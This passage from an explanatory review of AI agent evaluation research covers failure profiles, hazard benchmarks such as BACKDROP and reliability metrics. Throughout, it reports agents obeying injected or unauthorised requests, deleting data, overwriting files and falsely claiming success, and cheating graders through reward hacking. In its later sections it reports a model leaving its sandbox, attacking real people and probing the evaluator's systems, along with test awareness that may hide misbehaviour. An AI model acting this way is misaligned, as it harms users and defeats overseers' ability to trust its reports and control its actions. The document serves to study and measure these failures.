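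GPT-OSS-120B fits the two regimes least well. Naik and colleagues place it in the bottom group by score, but cite it alongside GPT-5.2 Pro as an example of how frontier models fail. Both models come from OpenAI, and their shares of each of the five failure types differ by no more than two percentage points. Qwen3-Max, from Alibaba, scored about one point higher than GPT-OSS-120B but had a very different mix of failures. The six models' shares of omitted calls divide cleanly by developer, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on one side and Alibaba and DeepSeek on the other, but not by score.

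This pattern across six models is enough to show that a model's score doesn't determine its error profile, but not that its family does. Only two of the models share a developer, and the best and worst scores are less than ten points apart. A family effect is plausible, because a developer tends to reuse training data and methods across its models and could easily teach all of them to prefer too few calls or too many.

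Seven of the paper's eight authors work at Vectara, whose agent platform is one of the three harnesses tested. The paper also proposes guardrails that inspect each tool call, so the company has an interest in showing that agents need them. That interest doesn't obviously favour one explanation of the error profiles over another.

### The harness and the judge

The harness probably doesn't explain the pattern in *Guardian Agent Bench*, because each model's mix of failures stayed within about three percentage points across the three harnesses.

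Differences between harnesses are a more serious worry in *Embodied First Exam*, where the main comparison runs most models in their own developer's harness. Google's harness, Antigravity CLI, ends the session when a content filter blocks one of Gemini's replies. OpenAI's Codex sends the request again, and Anthropic's Claude Code asks the model to continue. Filters cut short 153 of Gemini 4 Argon's attempts and none of GPT-6 Astra's or Claude Opus 5.5's. *Embodied First Exam* sensibly excludes these attempts from its failure analysis, since including them could have made early stopping look like a trait of the model.

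The model that writes and judges the tests can also affect a failure profile. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, including the sequences of calls that count as correct, and then judged the runs. If a Claude model tends to check a calendar for conflicts before adding an event, it may make that check part of the correct sequence, and a model that skips it has then "omitted a required call". Other Claude models may share the habit, which could be part of why Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest omission rate. Two people reviewed each scenario, and the judge's verdicts matched human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Naik and colleagues don't report a similar check on how the judge sorted failures into types.

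*Embodied First Exam* has a similar problem. GPT-6.1 Sol, a relative of GPT-6 Astra, wrote most of the failure labels, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rest and reviewed them all. The two models left the cause of a failure blank at different rates, so the paper advises against comparing agents by cause. Whether a gripper touched an object is less open to interpretation than why the agent failed. The weaker agents also had a higher rate of missed contact in all 19 task groups with enough data to compare, so label bias is a less likely explanation for that difference.

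### Systematic and random errors

Another way to ask whether failures change in kind is to run the same task many times. An agent might make the same mistake each time or a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from an Anthropic research programme, measure the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

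Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each run by which of the software's tests it passes. If an agent passes a given test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Therefore:

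error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = *p*

Two agents with the same 75% accuracy can therefore differ in incoherence. It is 0.75 for an agent that has a 75% chance of passing each test, and 0 for one that always passes the same three quarters of the tests.

The formula also means that incoherence rises automatically if an agent improves evenly across tests. Incoherence is a share of failures, so it can rise while the failures it describes become rarer. If the agent's chance of passing each test goes from 50% to 90%, for example, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

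To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They sampled at least 30 answers to each multiple-choice question. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Because the models belong to one family, a difference between developers can't explain the result. It's unclear whether this pattern on exam questions holds for agents.

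The Anthropic hot mess paper's evidence on agents concerns the length of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini each attempted the same tasks repeatedly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. For a given model and task, runs with more actions than usual had more random errors, even though they scored about as well as the shorter runs. Results on multiple-choice questions were similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that the multiple-choice result may be a property of the questions, because a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the answer options than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning.

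Hägele and colleagues' broader argument, that future AI failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, drew more criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, replied that the experiments don't support conclusions about future systems, and that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is far from the ordinary one. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, while a model with tiny errors is highly incoherent if those errors are mostly random.

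In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, defended the result on scale, pointing out that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings and that the results were mixed in only one. But one of those two settings is a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, people, organisations and AI models, and in the other, researchers trained small models to imitate a simple mathematical procedure. The mixed result comes from the only setting in which researchers measured language models of different sizes on ordinary questions, so it should probably count most here.

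Incoherence is a poor measure of harm, whatever it is called. An agent that sometimes stalls and sometimes deletes a file could have the same incoherence as one that sometimes stalls and sometimes misspells a name. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence lumps together failures with different causes and remedies. The split between bias and variance is more useful for choosing a remedy than for judging harm. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias didn't change. Repetition can therefore reduce random errors but not systematic ones. It is of little use once an agent has taken an irreversible action.

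### How to separate capability from family

If capability shapes the error profile, then a developer's large and small models should fail differently, and models from different developers with equal scores should fail alike. If family shapes it, the opposite should hold. The published results already allow a few such comparisons:

| Models compared | Measure | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
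| **Same developer** | | | |
| Qwen-3-32B and Qwen-3-4B | Ran out of steps, per run | 19% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | Ran out of steps, per run | 34% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | No contact, per stage needing contact | 3.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B | Omitted calls, share of failures | 57% | 55% |
| **Similar score, different developers** | | | |
| GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B | Ran out of steps, per run | 17% | 19% |
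| Qwen3-Max and GPT-OSS-120B | Omitted calls, share of failures | 39% | 55% |

Basic failures seem to depend on capability. They drop sharply from weaker to stronger models by the same developer, including between the two Gemini models, which share a harness. GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, which score about the same, also run out of steps about equally often. Whether an agent tends to skip calls or repeat them seems to depend more on the model's family, but the evidence covers very few models, and the two from OpenAI differ by only four points in score.

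A proper test would run at least three models of different strength from each of several developers in the same harness, several times per task. Varying how long a single model may reason would also help, because that changes its performance without changing its training. Code should label the failures where it can. The rest should be labelled by judges that come from developers outside the comparison and don't know which model produced each run. The analysis would then compare models of equal ability from different developers, which psychometricians formalise as differential item functioning.

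This design still wouldn't prevent masking, because weak agents would fail before reaching the later stages. To measure later-stage failures, researchers could start every agent partway through the task. The simulator behind *Embodied First Exam* can already save and restore its state, and in one experiment GPT-6 Astra used this to retry hard stages without repeating the whole task. Researchers could use the same feature to start all eight agents with the fridge open and the tomato in the gripper, then count how many drop it.

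## Hazards that affect strong and weak agents differently

Most of the benchmarks described so far put an agent in an environment with little beyond what the task needs. A deployed agent also encounters other people's messages and tools that sometimes break, which cause additional failures. To measure these failures, Lia and Dipta built BACKDROP, a September 2026 benchmark that keeps each task fixed and changes only its surroundings. Their paper, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, reports that four everyday hazards together cut the average pass rate of 16 models from 69.5% to 31.3%, and that the strongest models lose the most. That ranking depends on how one measures the loss, but it is clearer that strong and weak agents fail because of different hazards.

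### One task, up to six worlds

BACKDROP builds on AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps that include email, text messages, a shop and the payment service Venmo. Lia and Dipta used 618 AppWorld tasks that require the agent to change something. Each task has one version with no hazard, up to four with a single hazard each, and one with all the hazards at once, for a total of 3,678 versions. The instruction and the correct result are the same in every version of a task. Thirteen models attempted each version four times and three attempted each once, for 202,290 runs.

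In one task, the user wants the agent to change their Venmo password to one they have chosen. The four hazards look like this:

| Hazard | What happens | In the password task |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Someone with no say over the task asks for a change to it | Michael, who is close to the user, emails to suggest a different password |
| Injection | Text in a record asks whoever reads it to do something unrelated | An email from a lookalike Venmo address asks for the new password in reply |
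| Boundary | Someone asks for an action in an app that the task doesn't involve | Jordan, a friend, asks for the new password by text message |
| Fault | An action returns an error that doesn't show whether it took effect | The first attempt to change the password returns such an error |

Repeating a password change is harmless. If the failed action was a payment, though, an agent that tries again without checking may pay twice.

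AppWorld's original grader decides whether a run passes. A second program reads the call log, the final state of the apps and the agent's messages, and records which of seven failure modes occurred. Two language models audited 200 runs, and each one's judgments matched at least 95% of the second program's verdicts.

### What each hazard costs

Lia and Dipta define the cost of a hazard as the share of clean passes that it removes:

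cost = 1 − (pass rate with the hazard ÷ clean pass rate)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.6% of the clean tasks and 45.6% of those with the authority hazard alone, a relative drop of about 53%. Both pass rates cover only the tasks that can carry the hazard. The table below compares the five models with the highest clean pass rates and the five with the lowest. The group figures are approximate.

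| Hazard | Mean cost, 16 models | Top five | Bottom five | Correlation with clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 42.2% | 55% | 28% | +0.79 |
| Fault | 21.8% | 7% | 34% | −0.89 |
| Boundary | 19.3% | 40% | 6% | +0.84 |
| Injection | 9.7% | 6% | 10% | −0.18 (not significant) |

Weak agents lose most to the failed write, which barely affects the strongest ones. Strong agents lose most to requests from other people.

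Strong agents handle ambiguous errors better because they usually check whether the action took effect before repeating it. The top five agents mishandled this fault in about 30% of runs, compared with about 64% for the bottom five. Many of the unchecked repeats did no damage because the app refused them.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found a similar trend in a separate test of nine models, but not for every kind of failure. When a service had carried out a request but returned a server error, six frontier models duplicated the action in 8% of runs and two weaker models in 47%. When the first request was still on its way, the frontier models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and tried again before it went through. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw no error, and nearly every model had a duplicate rate of about 75%. Being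 more careful helps an agent only if there is something for it to check. For the other cases, Li's remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Offering keys on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

### Meeting a hazard and giving in to it

An agent can't obey a message it never reads. Lia and Dipta therefore measure exposure, the share of runs in which a hazard's text reached the agent. Averaging their results for the compound world gives:

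| Hazard | Met it, top five | Met it, bottom five | Gave in after meeting it, top five | Gave in after meeting it, bottom five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 96% | 56% | 43% | 47% |
| Boundary | 93% | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| Injection | 70% | 43% | 8% | 25% |

The fault isn't in the table because every agent that attempts the action gets the error.

Strong agents met every hazard more often than weak agents, but the consequences differed by hazard. They were about as likely as weak agents to obey an authority message once they had read it, but they did more damage because they nearly always read it. This is another case of the masking problem, since weak agents had the same weakness but often skipped the messages that would have exposed it. Strong agents read more boundary requests and also gave in to them more often. They read more injected text too, but obeyed it much less, and the two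 effects roughly cancelled out.

These averages hide large differences between models of similar strength. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within two points of each other on the clean tasks. After reading the authority message, Astra obeyed it in 20% of runs and Sol in 57%.

Other studies give the boundary trend only partial support. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated limit, such as a ban on reassigning support tickets. The two weakest models stayed within the limits most often, in 87% and 76% of runs, but Caldwell and colleagues warn that a weak model can look safe because it never gets close to a limit. The other six models showed no clear trend. The most capable, Claude Opus 4.8, stayed within the limits in 70% of runs, and the second most capable, Claude Sonnet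 4.6, in 34%.

There is better evidence that vulnerability to injection attacks has little relationship to capability. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models and found only a weak correlation (−0.28) between attack success and a model's score on a general knowledge test. Attack success was more strongly correlated with the number of steps a model normally takes (about 0.50). However, a given model's longer runs were no more vulnerable than its shorter ones, which suggests that greater exposure to attacks during longer runs doesn't explain the correlation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and were again only weakly related to capability.

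### Whether the strongest agents lose most

The headline claim about BACKDROP is that the strongest models fall furthest. That holds in percentage points, but not as a proportion of what each model could do before:

| Models, by clean pass rate | Clean | Compound | Points lost | Share of passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 92.9% | 46.3% | 46.7 | 50% |
| Middle six | 71.3% | 28.7% | 42.6 | 60% |
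| Bottom five | 44.0% | 19.5% | 24.5 | 56% |

The bottom five started with only 44 points, so they could not have lost 46.7. In proportion, the top five lost slightly less than the bottom five. The odds of passing (passes divided by failures) again support the headline result, falling about fifteenfold for the top five and about threefold for the bottom five.

Percentage points are more useful to someone who has planned for an agent's clean failure rate, since each point is one more failure per hundred tasks. The proportion is better for judging how much of its demonstrated ability an agent keeps. Switching to a typical weak model wouldn't help on either measure, because the top five models still pass more than twice as many tasks as it does in the compound world.

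Four of the top five agents passed more tasks in the compound world, where all four hazards are present, than with the authority hazard alone. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 56.0% with all four and 45.6% with authority alone. In runs where it read the authority message, Fable acted on it 56% of the time when that was the only hazard and 37% of the time in the compound world. Perhaps a strong agent is less likely to act on any odd request when its inbox contains several, though Lia and Dipta don't test this. With authority alone, the strongest models lose more than weaker ones even in proportion (55% against 28%).

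The ranking changes too. GPT-6 Astra was fifth on the clean tasks and first in the compound world, where it passed 72.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from second to seventh, behind the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from a tie for third to eighth. The top five on the clean tasks were within six points of each other there, but 45 points apart in the compound world. Astra, Fable and Gemini ran only once, but with 618 tasks each, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The clean pass rates of these five agents therefore show very little about how well they cope with hazards.

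### False claims of success

An agent that sets Michael's password reports success because it has changed the password. When an agent read the authority message and no other hazard was present, it obeyed the message and reported success in 53% of runs. It finished the task as the user had asked in 30%, and stopped and said that it couldn't finish in fewer than 2%.

The average false-success rate, the share of failed runs that an agent reports as successful, rose from 81% in the clean world to 88% in the compound world. Most of the weaker models were already above 90% in the clean world, so they had little room to rise. The six models with the lowest rates in the clean world, all among the eight strongest, had the six largest increases. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 51% to 87%.

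These figures are shares of failures, and the change is larger when measured per run. Claude Fable 5.1 falsely claimed success in about 2% of clean runs and 36% of compound runs. Qwen3.5 122B, the model with the lowest clean pass rate, did so in about 65% and 83%. Fable was still more trustworthy, but its advantage shrank. Qwen's rate of false claims was about thirty times Fable's in clean runs and a little over twice Fable's in compound runs. A user who had learned from clean runs to trust Fable's reports would often be misled in compound runs.

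### How much depends on the test

Lia and Dipta wrote the hazards themselves, and the effects depend heavily on where they put them. Injected text turned 3.6% of clean passes into failures when it appeared in an email and 24.3% when it appeared in a text message. Boundary requests also caused more failures in texts than in emails (23.5% against 8.3%), while the rate for authority hazards was about 46% in both. These comparisons are rough because the emails and texts appeared in different tasks.

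The hazards may also rank differently elsewhere. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), injected instructions caused the largest drop in performance of any disturbance tested. Attackers in the public competition could also see how an agent responded and revise their text, whereas BACKDROP uses one fixed text per task. The small average effect of injection in BACKDROP is therefore weak evidence of how agents would fare against a determined attacker.

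Whether a prompt states an agent's limits also affects how often the agent exceeds them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but exceeded it in 17.1% of the same scenarios when that statement was removed. BACKDROP doesn't list the permitted apps, so an agent has to infer them from the task.

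Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, give another reason not to generalise from a few hand-built situations. They had three models continue 100 real coding sessions, steered into three situations, such as finding a colleague's password after the agent's own had failed. A different model misbehaved most often in each situation. On a scale from 1 to 10, each model's scores in its best and worst situations differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points, while different models' scores in the same situation differed by at most 0.43.

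The authority result has a more specific weakness. In 195 of the 206 scenarios behind the tasks, Lia and Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages first. In the password task, the user mentions that there may be emails "about this", which an agent could reasonably take to mean that the emails should affect what it does. The system prompt tells agents to do only what the user explicitly asks, but it also forbids them from asking anyone for confirmation, which a sensible assistant would do after reading Michael's email. The average of 42.2% may therefore be too high for agents that are free to ask. The added sentence could also explain part of the trend with capability, if strong agents read more messages because they follow instructions more thoroughly.

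Agents have also deferred to the wrong person outside AppWorld. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. Lia and Dipta also ran a small trial on ten unmodified tasks from AgentDojo, an existing injection benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash obeyed the authority message in 34 of 40 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 24 each. Injected text worked only on Luna, in seven runs, and AgentDojo's own attack worked on none of the three models. The trial supports the finding that authority is more dangerous than injection, but it can't show whether weaker agents would have resisted better, because all three models passed at least 79% of BACKDROP's clean tasks.

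## What a pass can conceal

The harm calculations so far are based on the assumptions that passing runs do no damage and that a pass is evidence the agent can do the task and would do it again. Both can be wrong, because an agent may pass by cheating or by luck, or may destroy something along the way. The response table records a 1 in all these cases, as it does for careful work.

### Harmful steps on the way to a pass

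*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the build. The grader scored the run as solved, although the deletion had destroyed weeks of computation.

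A safety audit of all these runs found the 65 unsafe actions mentioned earlier, about 2.6 per 100 runs. None was necessary for the task, most were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent never acknowledged a risk. Agents most often overwrote files (19), deleted data (17) or destroyed databases (13). Many of the actions came late in long runs, when an agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going.

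Most of the 65 were probably in runs that failed anyway. Only 3 to 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action, or 0.3% to 1.2%. The range is wide because two AI judges disagreed about which actions counted. Even the lower figure can matter, because expected harm needs a second term once passing runs can do damage:

expected harm per task = failure rate × average harm of a failure + pass rate × average harm of a pass

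In the earlier example, agent A passed 80% of its tasks, and its failures caused 0.299 units of harm per task if one deletion is as bad as 100 stalls. If 0.3% to 1.2% of its passing runs also contained a deletion, they would add between 0.2 and 1.0 units per task. Its passes could therefore cause from 70% as much harm as its failures to three times as much. The harm from passing runs also grows with the pass rate, unless stronger agents do less damage in the runs they pass.

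It's unclear whether they do. The audit doesn't compare models, and most of its runs come from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On WORLDBENCH, the benchmark of office tasks, hidden damage peaked among mid-range models. It was also far more common there than in the audit, partly because WORLDBENCH counted any change to an unrelated file, even if it was easy to undo.

Reading a run step by step doesn't reliably expose this kind of damage. 54% of the unsafe actions were in steps that human annotators had marked as correct. The annotators counted a step as a mistake only if it took the task off course, so deleting a directory to free up space didn't count as one.

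A pass can also hide ordinary mistakes. About 30% of the solved runs contained a mistake that the agent overcame. After a first mistake, agents still solved roughly three quarters of the software tasks, where failing tests often exposed the error, but fewer than a fifth of the terminal tasks, where they got less feedback. Passes therefore depend partly on the tests available to the agent, and a company that deploys the agent without such tests shouldn't expect the same pass rate.

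The researchers also found agents that faked success, for instance by submitting placeholder work. This happened mostly on open-ended scientific tasks, which had no automatic check to catch it.

### Cheating

Faked success is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how reward hacking starts and spreads, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking a rule in its instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. On these problems, a score based on the tests gives honest agents zero and rewards those that cheat.

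Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, they cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. A single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted also led agents working alone to cheat more often. Of the agents that read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that did not.

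An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the shared record, 59 went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat signals to other agents that cheating is allowed, and that any visible cheat also shows them a method that works. Both effects probably contribute, since agents copied rejected cheats but copied accepted ones far more often.

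Warnings from honest agents worked better. One cheater in a team led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning, and only 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem reached 30%, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

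Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and built a fault into every problem, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it happens in ordinary work. A Google DeepMind case study suggests that cheating can also start without being planted. The technology site tbreak reports that a group of AI agents genuinely solved 37 problems before one agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader. The exploit then helped the group clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. The group got a perfect score, though it had genuinely solved only about half the problems. About 24% of the agents objected to the cheating but had no way to stop it.

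Models differ greatly in how readily they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 58% and the much older GPT-4.1 86%, which doesn't suggest a simple relationship with capability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, again with no clear trend by capability. AISI thinks that how developers train a model has a large influence.

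Capability matters more for what a cheat can achieve. Vaid, citing Hu and colleagues, notes that a model may copy few cheats because it lacks the skill to make them work. AISI warns that more capable models may find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage. In one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model went outside the test environment and tried to get into AISI's own systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

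Asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably reveal cheating. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore has people review the run records before it publishes a capability score.

### Awareness of being tested

Training can cut this behaviour sharply from one release to the next. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often they use files or credentials from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding software bugs, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain the drop.

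However, the newer models might behave better because they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Suppose a model suspected a test 96% of the time and never left the sandbox in those cases, but otherwise left 39% of the time, as Mythos 5 did. Its measured rate would be 1.6% (4% × 39%), which is even lower than 3.1%.

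XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in another set of tests because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an analysis in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of the audited records for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, with less awareness of this kind. Awareness rose only modestly between models, while the sandbox rate fell by a factor of twelve.

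Training therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the audit and the sandbox are different tests, and the figures cheema quotes don't include Mythos 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about which way awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the sandbox rate for the effect of awareness, which weakens any safety argument that relies on the rate.

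A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, deliberately do worse (known as sandbagging), or become more reckless. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real, because a model that made the same mistake outside a test would do real harm.

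### Passing by luck

An agent that passes a task honestly and harmlessly may still have passed by luck. If one agent always passes the same 80% of tasks and another has an 80% chance of passing any task on each attempt, both average 80% accuracy. But if each attempts a randomly chosen task five times, the first has an 80% chance of passing every time, while the second has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

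Real agents fall somewhere in between. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed a benchmark on which 22 models had attempted 108 tasks three times each. Counting each combination of a model and a task as a pair, the results were:

| Result of three attempts | Share of pairs | Share of all passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 12.5% | 53% |
| Passed once or twice | 22.5% | 47% |
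| Failed every time | 65.0% | 0% |

Nearly half of the passing runs came from a model that failed the same task in at least one of its other two attempts. Newer agents can be much more consistent, as GPT-6 Astra was in *cua-speedrun*.

Lee argues that models often fail tasks they are capable of because they drift away from the usual way of doing them. For each task, Lee collects the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's adherence to this usual set is:

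adherence = number of tools in both the run and the usual set ÷ number of tools in either

When a model passed a task on some runs and failed it on others, its passing runs scored an average of 0.06 higher on this 0-to-1 scale. The gap was negligible for the first half of a run and became statistically significant only at the three-quarter mark. After a call to a tool outside the usual set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also found that errors clustered. On its software tasks, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one.

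Lee concludes that drift causes failure, since the model and task stay the same and only chance differs between runs. But chance could also produce some other mistake, after which the agent tries unusual tools because the usual ones no longer work. The gap's late appearance fits that explanation equally well.

Unusual tool calls may be a useful warning sign in either case. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence when they are three quarters complete would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting is safe only if the abandoned run hasn't already sent a payment or deleted a file.

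### Measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, measure repeatability as part of a broader idea of reliability that they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

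| Dimension | What it covers | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, similar steps and similar costs | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Divide accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats or reworded instructions by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Ask the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
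| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Have a language model check the run records |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

The metric that deals most directly with luck is outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that pass, then:

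outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

The agent that always passes the same 80% of tasks scores 1. The agent with an 80% chance on every task would score 0.36 over very many runs. With only five runs per task, it would average about 0.49, because it would pass some tasks all five times by chance and look more consistent than it is. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the metric makes sense only alongside accuracy.

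An early version of the outcome consistency formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so the score was in effect the share of tasks with unanimous results. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, put outcome consistency at 30% to 75%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* uses the corrected formula, and its scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

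Averaging the tracker's results for the five least and five most accurate of its 15 agents gives:

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Safety (reported separately) | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Reliability differs much less than accuracy between the least and most accurate agents, though it also had less room to rise. Allowing for that, the most accurate agents have a 66% lower failure rate, and their shortfall from perfect reliability is 44% smaller. Rule-breaking differs the most proportionally. The least accurate agents break rules in about 15% of tasks, compared with 3% for the most accurate.

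The outcome consistency scores imply that two runs of the same task would give different results about 18% of the time for the least accurate agents and 12% for the most accurate. If the most accurate agents had the same chance of passing every task, their results would differ roughly a third of the time. They are therefore closer to an agent that always passes the same tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Most models handled tool faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. These results don't cover more recent models such as GPT-6 Astra.

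Reliability may have improved even less than the overall score suggests. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that gains in accuracy alone wouldn't raise them, but the predictability score still partly depends on accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and its result, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score about 0.45 at 33% accuracy and 0.80 at 77%, without getting any better at judging its own work. The actual scores in the table are 0.57 and 0.81, and predictability accounts for about 70% of the difference in overall reliability.

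Another metric, discrimination, avoids this problem. It measures how often an agent is more confident about a task it passed than about one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. The least accurate agents average 0.60 and the most accurate 0.67, but the single most accurate agent scores only 0.54, so its confidence would be little help in deciding which results to check.

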